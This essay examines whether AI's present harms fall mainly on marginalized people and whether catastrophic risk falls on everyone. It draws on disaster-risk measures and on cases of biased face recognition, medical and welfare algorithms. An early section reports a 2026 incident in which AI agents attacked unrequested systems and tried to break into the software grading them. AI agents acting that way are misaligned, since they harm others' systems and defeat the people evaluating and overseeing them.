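# Who bears present AI harms and who bears catastrophic AI risk

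## The claim and the dispute it comes from

Public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) has two strands, one about present harm and the other about catastrophic risk. Present harm is damage that AI systems, or their production, are already doing to identifiable people. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes death or lasting loss for a large part of humanity, with human extinction as the extreme case. Many writers speak instead of existential risk, which includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

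Critics of AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems under control and out of dangerous hands, often say that AI's present harms fall on marginalized groups and the Global South. Marginalized groups are people with less power, money or legal protection than others in their society, often because of race, sex, disability, caste or migration status. The Global South is the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, most of them former colonies. These critics argue that the rich and powerful talk about an AI catastrophe because it would reach them too.

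### Two concerns and the people who press them

Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software misidentified her. She had contractions in the holding cell. Three years earlier, the same department had wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini told Syed (2023) about both arrests in *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*. Buolamwini became interested in the subject in 2015, when she found that a program detected her dark-skinned face only if she wore a white mask. She later founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which collects reports of such harms.

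Others who raise this concern have similar histories, and several have worked at the companies they criticize. Timnit Gebru, who worked with Buolamwini on an audit of commercial face-analysis systems, helped lead Google's ethical AI team until 2020. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her over a paper about the costs of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the models' tendency to promote racism. She now runs her own institute. Kate Crawford, whom the ACLU lists as a researcher at Microsoft, co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In Scientific American, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna added to the list of harms discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers.

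Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a recent warning about catastrophic risk in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) at the rival company OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the software that was grading them. Nobody was harmed and the damage was small. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the possible damage would keep growing after that. He also listed the use of AI for bioterrorism among the dangers.

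The people who press this second concern are generally better placed in the world. Many run or work for the leading AI companies. In 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of industry leaders signed it, and *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) notes that more than 100 professors of AI did too. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

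### From Crawford to Buolamwini, 2016–2023

The claim about who worries, and why, is at least ten years old. Crawford's 2016 essay in the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, opened with Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose warnings about machines smarter than humans had by then drawn millions of dollars and many conferences. Crawford called this hand-wringing a distraction from the sexism and racism that engineers were already building into the algorithms that sort people and choose what to advertise to them. In a tweet shared by the account pennmkse, Crawford described the essay as being about race, gender and "why billionaires fear the rise of an AI apex predator". Nothing hunts an apex predator, so the image suggests that billionaires fear a superior machine because nothing else stands above them.

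In 2023, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made the same thought explicit. She had organized Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones, and says the company pushed her out in 2019. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had just left Google to warn that AI might learn to destroy humanity. He said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker responded in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She said present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in precarious jobs, and may well be existential for them. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me." In her view, a man with millions of dollars feels no threat from a biased algorithm, but he would feel one from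 a machine that displaced men like him from the top. This is her interpretation of Hinton's motive, not something he said, and he did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes at length from a Slate interview in which Whittaker broadened her point about one man to address an argument. She said that low-wage workers, minorities and people in countries on the edge of climate disaster are already under threat. Holding out for a danger that "also includes the most privileged person in the entire world", she argued, implies that threats to everyone else do not count until they reach that person. Most later versions of the claim descend from this one or resemble it.

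Whittaker also set catastrophic risk aside because she thought it was largely made up. She saw no evidence that large models had a spark of consciousness, and she thought people could still unplug the servers. The warnings of 2026 rest on what AI agents do, so they don't depend on machines being conscious. Her doubt that the risk is real is separate from her argument about who would suffer, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero doesn't need the second argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is an example. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he also complains that end-of-the-world talk makes existing harms worse, but his first objection is that extinction by 2030 is absurd.

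Buolamwini made her version of the claim in an October 2023 essay for MIT Technology Review. She wrote that AI can already endanger lives without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Her examples were software that wrongly marks people as criminal suspects, police robots, and self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians. She concluded that existing systems with demonstrated harms are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones because they are real. Taken literally, this reasoning is incomplete, because the danger of something that has not happened depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be.

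Her wider point about slow deaths still holds despite the objection. She told Syed about software that gradually shortens lives, without any attacker, by denying tenants a home or steering them to polluted districts. She calls the people harmed "the excoded", but does not limit the word to the marginalized. She told Syed that nobody is immune, and her examples include the actor Tom Hanks, whose computer-generated double advertised a service he had never endorsed.

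### The exchange of September 2026

The argument intensified again three years later. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk.

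In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. This and the swarm incident had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he did not propose a halt. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and called for limits that companies in democratic countries, and later all countries, would agree on. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk said they agreed. Dissent came from the right as well as the left. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* also reported President Trump's complaint that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger.

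Two days later, The Intercept published Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026). Lennard declined to guess what the executives really believed. She argued that, whatever their beliefs, talk of existential risk gave them a convenient way to avoid addressing the harms their products were already doing, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was spreading across party lines. She added that the people who profit from AI would likely also profit from investment in AI safety. Gebru argued similarly on 1 October in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), where she called the process regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it.

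Branko Marcetic gave a different answer in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He thought rogue agents and superintelligence were worth worrying about, but complained that the fixation on them hid what error-ridden AI was already doing. His main example, taken from CNN, is a US military analyst who used a chatbot to report on the cargo of a Chinese ship. The chatbot falsely reported parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and forces had set out to board the ship, with planes in the air, before officials saw that the report was nonsense. Marcetic also cited AI-assisted targeting in Iran and Gaza, and college students who let chatbots do their thinking. The ship incident is hard to assign to only one of the two concerns, because it has already happened but was frightening mainly because it could have led to war between nuclear powers.

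Samrat X and Sharma (2026) gave a third response in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published by the Indian news site Newslaundry. They wrote that most people either believe that AI may kill everyone, believe that the executives are out to fool everyone, or do not know. They proposed a fourth camp for people who accept both beliefs, since someone can exaggerate a real danger for profit.

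### The argument in steps

No one of these critics sets the whole argument out in order, though Whittaker comes close. Put together, it runs:

1. Present harms fall mainly on marginalized people.
2. Catastrophic risk falls on everyone, the privileged included.
3. This is why privileged people attend to catastrophic risk.
4. So to put catastrophic risk first is to discount the people whom AI is already harming.

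Records of arrests, wages, benefits and pollution can be used to test the first step, and the word "mainly" allows for exceptions such as Tom Hanks and Marcetic's students. The second step depends on the type of catastrophe, because extinction and a crippled internet would affect people differently.

Critics use the third step in two forms. Crawford and Whittaker say the privileged worry about catastrophe because it is the one AI danger that could affect them. Lennard and Gebru say executives talk about it because doing so serves their interests, an explanation that would hold even if a catastrophe spared every billionaire. The reply from Samrat X and Sharma applies to both forms, because having a motive to believe something does not make it false. Opinion polls can help settle the underlying factual question of whether the privileged do worry more than other people.

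The conclusion needs a premise that the first three steps do not supply. One candidate is that attention is scarce, so working on one danger leaves less effort for the other. *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now*, a 2024 joint letter from Data & Society, reflected this fear when it urged the US standards agency NIST not to let speculative harms overshadow well-known ones. Brauner and Chan, who take the risk of doom seriously, held that people should talk about present harms too, which makes sense only if there is room for both. Whittaker's charge does not depend on scarcity, because she objects to a ranking in which a threat becomes serious when it reaches the top of society. That ranking would be objectionable even with unlimited money and time.

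### Three replies

One reply is that catastrophic risk does not fall on everyone equally. Most of the catastrophes people fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or the collapse of food distribution and payment networks, would leave survivors, and wealthier people may be much more likely to be among them. If so, catastrophic risk could fall hardest on the people most affected by present harm, and a critic who cares about them would have a reason to care about that risk too.

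Another reply is that even if a catastrophe would kill everybody, the danger would not be a privileged person's problem just because it also threatens the privileged. A data worker in Nairobi (someone who labels the material used to train AI systems) would die just as Amodei would, and most of the dead would be people with little money or power.

The last reply comes from Indigenous and decolonial scholars, who trace present institutions and ideas back to colonial rule. They dispute both sides' assumption that catastrophe lies in the future, because some peoples have already lived through the end of their world or are living through it now.

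## What it means to bear a harm or a risk

Critics say that AI's present harms fall on marginalized people and that a catastrophe would fall on everyone. "Fall on" can mean several things, and some of the dispute comes from people switching between these meanings. Disaster researchers have studied for about thirty years why the same earthquake or flood ruins some people and barely affects others, and their terms make the critics' claim precise enough to test.

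### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) keeps the field's official vocabulary. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) defines the term as the potential loss of life, injury or damage over a given period, which depends on hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. The formula in PreventionWeb's *Vulnerability*, a page on a UN site about disasters, leaves out capacity and multiplies the other three. For a single person it becomes:

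expected loss = probability of the hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the source of danger, such as a flood, a virus or a faulty piece of software. Exposure is the chance that the hazard, if it occurs, reaches a given person. Vulnerability is how badly it then hurts them. Some older definitions counted exposure as part of vulnerability, but PreventionWeb separates them because a hazard can reach people without doing them much harm. For example, a family in a concrete tower on a flood plain is more exposed to flooding but less vulnerable to it than a family in a mud house on a hill.

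Harm also depends on people's ability to recover. In *Unbreakable*, a World Bank study of 117 countries, Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues (2017) account for this by dividing the product by "socioeconomic resilience". They define resilience as the ratio of the value of the assets a disaster destroys to the loss of well-being that follows. They estimate it at 81 percent in Denmark and 25 percent in Guatemala, so a dollar of damage in Guatemala hurts the country as much as a four-dollar fall in consumption shared by everyone. Savings, insurance and government aid all raise resilience, and poor people tend to have less of each. After floods and landslides in Nepal in 2011, only 6 percent of the very poor sought help from the government, compared with almost 90 percent of the well-off.

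Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, brought exposure and vulnerability into the study of existential risk. They thought the field had concentrated on hazards that could destroy humanity on their own, such as an asteroid or a superintelligence. A world that depends on a few staple crops, shared computer systems and weak global institutions might also collapse after a modest shock, or after many small, unnoticed ones. These slower routes are the "boring apocalypses" of the title. They argued that a superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe but isn't necessary for one. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda could weaken the cooperation that countries need to deal with other dangers.

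Liu and colleagues also write risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure, but they warn in a note that the formula only shows how the variables relate and is not a mathematically valid equation. In the version for one person, the product exactly equals the person's expected loss if exposure is a probability, vulnerability is the average loss among those the hazard reaches, and everyone else loses nothing.

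Liu and colleagues make an exception for a few hazards so enormous that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that makes our part of space uninhabitable. The critics' claim that catastrophe falls on everyone is most defensible for these hazards. With smaller ones, differences between people can affect who dies. Liu and colleagues do not examine these differences because they treat humanity as one system. They mention growing global inequality, but as something that makes the whole system more fragile. The terms hazard, vulnerability and exposure also work for groups within humanity, and Singh and Vale later used them to compare the Global North and South in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*.

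### A population of 1,000

A hypothetical population of 100 wealthy people and 900 others faces three hazards. Hazard A, perhaps a faulty identification program, harms 1 percent of the wealthy and 10 percent of the others. Hazard B kills everyone. Hazard C, perhaps an engineered virus, reaches 40 percent of the wealthy and 80 percent of the others. It kills 5 percent of the wealthy people it reaches and 15 percent of the others it reaches. The rate ratio in the table is the rate of harm among the others divided by the rate among the wealthy.

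| Hazard | Wealthy victims (of 100) | Other victims (of 900) | Rate ratio | Others' share of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harms) | 1 | 90 | 10 | 99% |
| B (kills) | 100 | 900 | 1 | 90% |
| C (kills) | 2 | 108 | 6 | 98% |

The ratio of 6 for hazard C is the product of two smaller ratios. Non-wealthy people are twice as likely to catch the virus and three times as likely to die once infected. A researcher who counted only infections would report a ratio of 2, and one who looked only at hospital death rates might report 3. Both would understate the difference. If the families of the non-wealthy dead were also twice as likely to lose their homes afterwards, the ratio for losing both a relative and a home would be 12.

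Real disadvantages multiply in the same way. Hallegatte and colleagues report that when Mumbai flooded in 2005, the water was 71 percent more likely to reach a poor household than an average one. Poor households also lost about 60 percent more than non-poor ones as a share of their wealth. Multiplied together, these differences make a poor household's expected loss, as a share of its wealth, about 2.7 times that of a non-poor one. The true gap is somewhat wider, because the average in the first comparison includes poor households.

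Gaps in exposure and vulnerability can also offset each other. Suppose hazard C arrived with business travellers, and so reached 80 percent of the wealthy and 40 percent of the others. If each group's death rate among the infected stayed the same, 4 percent of the wealthy and 6 percent of the others would die, and the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5. Working out who would bear a catastrophe therefore requires considering both exposure and vulnerability.

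The probability of the hazard does not affect these ratios, because it is the same for both groups and cancels out. So people who disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is likely can still agree about who would bear it. Probability does matter when comparing different hazards. If hazard A is happening now and hazard B has a 1 percent chance of happening, each non-wealthy person faces a 10 percent chance of harm from A and a 1 percent chance of death from B. Which is worse depends on how bad the harm from A is.

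The ratio of death rates can mislead when a catastrophe kills almost everyone. If a far deadlier version of hazard C killed 90 of the 100 wealthy people and 891 of the 900 others, the death rates would be 90 and 99 percent, a ratio of only 1.1. But 10 wealthy people would survive and only 9 others. A wealthy person would have been ten times as likely to live, and the wealthy would go from a tenth of the population to more than half of the survivors. A study of whether wealth protects people in an extreme disaster should therefore compare survival rates as well as death rates.

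The usual ways of classifying AI risks do not record any of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies risks by cause and severity. It calls a risk catastrophic once it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population over a wide area but leaves room for recovery. Hazard C would meet that definition if it were scaled up to the whole world, and it would still meet it if most of the people it killed were wealthy.

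### Five questions

When people argue about whom AI's dangers fall on, they may be asking any of these:

1. Rate: whose chance of harm is higher?
2. Share: who makes up most of the victims?
3. Relative loss: who loses most compared with what they have?
4. Benefit: who gains from the activity that creates the danger?
5. Choice: who took the risk, and on whom did they impose it?

The difference between rate and share is clearest for extinction. A critic can say that hazard B does not affect the poor disproportionately, since its rate ratio is 1. A defender of work on catastrophic risk can answer that 90 percent of the dead would not be wealthy. Both are right, but the 90 percent only reflects the non-wealthy share of the population. A group that large makes up most of the victims of nearly any hazard. If a hazard harmed half of 100 wealthy people and a tenth of 900 others, the wealthy would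 be harmed at five times the rate, but the others would still be 90 of the 140 victims.

A small group can instead have the higher rate of harm but the smaller share of it. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people belong to an ethnic minority, and that a program wrongly accuses 10 percent of them and 2 percent of everyone else. The minority's rate is five times as high, but its members are only 10 of the 28 people accused. Saying that this harm falls "mainly" on the minority would be right about the rate but wrong about the share. For most complaints about discrimination, the rate is the better measure because it compares how the program treats one person with how it treats another.

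People who face the same danger can benefit unequally from the activity that creates it. Suppose the activity behind hazard B brings in $1 million a year, of which the wealthy receive 90 percent. Each wealthy person gets $9,000 and each of the others about $111. They all run the same risk of death, but each wealthy person receives 81 times as much. Someone could reasonably object to this arrangement while accepting that extinction would kill everybody.

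Choice is harder to measure. Liu and colleagues conclude that people sometimes accept exposure for the sake of culture, history, identity or their livelihoods. Their example is New Orleans, which lies between the Gulf of Mexico, a lake and the Mississippi River. After Hurricane Katrina, some people argued for abandoning the city, but the US government gave residents incentives to return and spent billions on rebuilding, even though it knew the city would remain unsafe. Some residents do choose to accept the risk, but people who cannot afford to live anywhere else have little choice. PreventionWeb notes that economic pressure forces people into unsafe places.

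At the other extreme, Liu and colleagues cite private attempts to send messages to alien civilizations. If a hostile species received one, a few enthusiasts would have put all of humanity in danger without asking. Building very powerful AI is more like this than like moving back to New Orleans, since a few companies make the decisions and could harm people who have never used their products. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with "our lives", he was objecting to an imposed risk. This complaint does not divide rich from poor very neatly, because a wealthy surgeon in Lagos has hardly more say over what an AI company in San Francisco builds than a data worker in Nairobi does.

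Blame for vulnerability also varies. Liu and colleagues separate weaknesses that come with being human from those that people cause by omission, negligence or intention. The lack of a defence against asteroids is an omission. Relying on computer chips with known security flaws is closer to negligence. An intelligence service that keeps a software flaw secret to exploit later leaves everyone vulnerable intentionally. Two groups could suffer equally from a cyberattack even if only one of them helped leave the flaw open.

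### When the rich lose more money

In some harms, a rich person loses more money than a poor person, but the poor person loses their home. Suppose a storm hits 10 percent of the wealthy and 10 percent of the others in the population of 1,000. Each wealthy victim owns $3 million and loses $300,000. Each of the other victims owns only a $20,000 house and loses it.

The rate ratio is 1, and 90 of the 100 victims are not wealthy. The wealthy victims lose $3 million altogether and the others lose $1.8 million, so the wealthy bear most of the damage in money. But the others lose more relative to what they own, since each of them loses everything and each wealthy victim loses a tenth. Relative loss is the better measure of who bears more, because the wealthy still have somewhere to live.

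Relative loss can also be a misleading measure of harm. A newly qualified doctor with no savings might lose everything she owns when a thief takes her laptop, but she can replace it out of her next salary. The severity of a harm depends on how the loss changes a person's life and for how long, so the ability to recover belongs in the formula.

In a worldwide study, Hallegatte and colleagues estimated that the poorest fifth of people in each country suffer 11 percent of the asset losses from natural disasters, but 47 percent of the losses in well-being. The choice of measure can change what a government does. They describe two flood defences of similar cost, one that would prevent $10 million of damage a year in a rich district and one that would prevent $5 million in a poor area. A government using a conventional analysis would choose the first, even if the second would spare people far more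 hardship.

The same reversal appears in their global estimates. Suppose every country cut the share of its population exposed to natural hazards by 5 percent. If everyone protected were in the poorest fifth, the world would avoid $7 billion of damage a year and gain the equivalent of $40 billion in well-being. If they were all in the richer four-fifths, it would avoid $19 billion of damage but gain only $22 billion in well-being.

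The World Bank's later *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that measures aimed at people with low incomes usually prevent more loss of well-being per dollar spent. It estimated that, on average across 132 countries, a dollar of disaster damage does as much harm as a two-dollar fall in consumption spread evenly over the nation. The 2017 estimate was about $1.60.

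Counting only money can also harm the poor directly. PreventionWeb describes research on humanitarian aid which found that officials and villagers often assumed that the people with the largest losses were the most vulnerable. This favoured the well-off, who had more to lose, and let local elites claim both aid and influence.

The well-being figures depend on a judgement about how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one. Some such judgement is unavoidable, because treating every dollar as equal is also a judgement, and a much less plausible one when the loss is somebody's only home. But the 47 percent figure would change if Hallegatte and colleagues assumed a larger or smaller difference. They also leave death, injury and psychological harm out of their model, so it cannot be used to compare losses in a catastrophe that kills a large part of the population.

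## Automated decisions: race, poverty and wrongful treatment

Police, hospitals, welfare offices and employers use software to help decide whom to arrest, treat, investigate or hire. Researchers have measured effects on different groups more often for these decisions than for most other present AI harms. The decisions are therefore a good test of the first step in the critics' argument, that present harms fall mainly on marginalized people.

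### Face recognition

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score passes a threshold, the system reports a match. A false negative is a missed match between two photos of the same person. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, which can put an innocent person in jail.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit, *Gender Shades*, made the racial gaps in face analysis famous. It tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ identified people's sex from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No product was wrong about more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst was wrong about 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini soon repeated the test and found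 that Microsoft had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women from 20.8 percent to 1.5 percent. Both audits tested how well the products classified sex, but police use face recognition to identify individuals, which is a different task.

The US standards agency NIST tests how well face recognition systems identify people. According to its *FRTE Demographics*, NIST compares good portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. It sets each system's threshold so that about one comparison in 33,000 produces a false match overall, then measures how that rate varies between groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that, in the results from March 2025, the false match rate across the ten best systems was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans,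 and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. The most accurate system wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 among West African women over 65.

One likely cause is that the training data contains too few faces from some groups. A system trained on few West African faces does not learn the features that distinguish them, so it gives high similarity scores to photos of different people, even when the photos are high-quality.

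People in the industry think the real gap is smaller. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that racial groups differ by a factor of about 1.5 in practice. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked systems show very low differences, but gives no figures. NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for race, cameras and labelling mistakes may differ between countries, and estimates for narrow groups are noisy. These weaknesses in NIST's ratios could explain part of a 23-fold gap, but probably not most of it.

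Whether the gaps have narrowed depends on how one measures them. If a system's error rates for two groups fall from 4 and 2 percent to 2 and 1 percent, the gap has halved in percentage points, but the ratio is still 2. The best systems' rate of missed matches fell by two-thirds between 2020 and 2025 in NIST's test on high-quality portraits, so gaps in percentage points have been shrinking. The ratios have no clear trend, since some companies have reduced theirs from one version to the next while others' have grown.

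### Why wrongful arrests continue

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (June 2026) reports that 15 people are known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a false facial recognition match. The count leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Kentucky police arrested for check fraud in 2024, so the known total is at least 16.

The ACLU does not break its count down by race. In April 2026, Yu and Wessler named 14 of the people arrested in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* and wrote that most known cases involved Black people. Press reports identify at least eight of the 14 as Black, including Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff in Detroit, and at least three as white. Black people are about 14 percent of the US population, so their rate of known wrongful arrest is roughly eight times that of everyone else. In 2024, Biometric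 Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT* counted six Black people among seven known cases, which gives a ratio of about 37 by the same calculation. Both ratios come from so few cases that one more arrest can change them a lot. Still, white people have made up a growing share of the known cases.

Better software has not ended these arrests, partly because police use much worse pictures than NIST uses in its tests. Police in St. Louis identified Christopher Gatlin from a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail. Even with pictures taken at a kiosk, the best system missed matches about 18 times as often as it did with mugshots.

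The size of the database matters too. British police search more than 19 million custody photographs. If a system wrongly matched only one pair of strangers in a million, a search of that database would still turn up about 19 innocent people. (This assumes that the system compares the suspect's photo with each stored photo separately, which not all of them do.)

Many investigative searches don't use a threshold. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST scientist, describes systems that return a fixed number of candidates, such as the best eight, however low their scores. If the culprit isn't in the database, every name on the list is wrong, and avoiding a misidentification depends on the officer who reviews it. People are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces, and worse when tired or hurried.

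Police then often make the error harder to detect by putting the candidate's picture into a photo lineup. The software picked the candidate for resembling the culprit, so the picture looks more like the culprit than the filler pictures do, and a witness who chooses it seems to confirm the match independently. Yu and Wessler trace at least seven of the wrongful arrests to such lineups. In other cases police ignored plain evidence that they had the wrong person. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

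Rules about evidence may therefore prevent more wrongful arrests than a better algorithm would. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police can no longer seek a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that the department's searches have fallen by 91 percent since 2023. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead, holding that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest.

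British police reduced racial bias in their facial recognition searches, then reversed the change. Official tests of the algorithm behind the national police database found that, at one of its lower settings, it produced false positives in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The rate for Black people was almost 140 times the rate for white people. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change the next month.

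Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a false match. The software was also old, and its vendor said later versions had much less bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Minorities bore most of the false matches partly because police chose to keep using an old product at a setting that gave them more leads.

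### A health algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan (2019), is an influential study of a medical algorithm. US hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. It accurately predicted patients' healthcare costs, but the hospitals needed a measure of their health needs. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors could consider others above the 55th.

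The designers wanted to find the patients who most needed care. They trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year, because sick people usually cost more and every hospital has billing records. They left race out of the data. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The difference was about $1,800 a year for patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients are more likely to be poor, which makes it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and doctors may also treat them differently. The algorithm correctly predicted these lower costs, and the hospital took the lower scores as a sign of better health.

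Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar medical costs, so a test of the algorithm's accuracy would have found nothing wrong. But at the cutoff for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

To estimate how many people the hospital had passed over, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff for automatic qualification with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Changing what the model predicted had a smaller effect. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, the Black share of the top 3 percent was 14.1 percent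 in a model that predicted cost and 26.7 percent in one that predicted chronic illness.

The bias appeared only when the researchers compared equally ill patients. Black people were 12 percent of the patients but a larger share of those in the programme, even before the correction, so an auditor who looked only at their share might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. The company that sold the algorithm confirmed the finding in its own national data. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

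### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare, and poorer parents receive more. From 2013 the tax authority scored applications with a risk model, which Amnesty International described in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. The model learned from past cases which applications were likely to contain errors or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. It used Dutch nationality as a variable and gave higher scores to applicants who didn't have it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The government later admitted that the model had also given higher scores to people with low incomes.

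The officials who checked an application did not know why the model had scored it as risky, so they couldn't tell the parents what they had supposedly done wrong. They often stopped the payments and demanded proof. Under the strict reading of the law that courts upheld until 2019, a missing signature or a small unpaid fee could cost a family its whole benefit for the year. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The authority labelled some of them grossly negligent or deliberate offenders, and then refused them the usual payment plan.

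Tens of thousands of families suffered this treatment. Some lost their homes, jobs or marriages. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authorities took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, although Statistics Netherlands later compared these families with similar ones and found no sign that the affair had made child removal more likely.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and their clients, often immigrants, for fraud without using the model to select them. The harsh repayment rules came from the law and the courts. Nobody has established how many families would have been spared without the model, but it did direct those rules at foreigners and poor people.

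### Why poor people meet these systems more and contest them less

Much of the inequality in these cases comes from unequal exposure to the software, which can occur even when the software is equally accurate for everyone. A Dutch couple who earned too much to receive a large benefit had little to repay. Well-off people seldom apply for welfare, so models that look for welfare fraud seldom assess them. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of fraud, which did not affect people who had kept their jobs. When the state reviewed about 22,000 of the accusations, it found that 93 percent were wrong.

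Businesses and police also choose where to use face recognition. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid put it mainly in shops in non-white neighbourhoods, where false matches led staff to confront customers and to search an 11-year-old girl. Mugshot databases contain people police have arrested. If Black people are overrepresented in such a database, a search finds more Black lookalikes, which compounds the higher error rate per comparison.

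Once an error happens, it does more damage to people with little money. Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman in Florida, had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to get out of jail. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent almost six months in custody for a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She couldn't pay her bills and lost her home. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she is suing for $10 million. A wealthy suspect could have posted bail and paid a lawyer to find the evidence that they were elsewhere. Dillon and Lipps are both white, and poverty explains much of the harm in cases like theirs.

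### Audits of language models

Employers, lenders and hospitals can now ask a language model for a judgement about a person, and researchers test these models by changing only the person's identity. They might submit the same résumé twice, once with a name common among white Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans. Hiring audits have produced conflicting results about which groups the models disadvantage.

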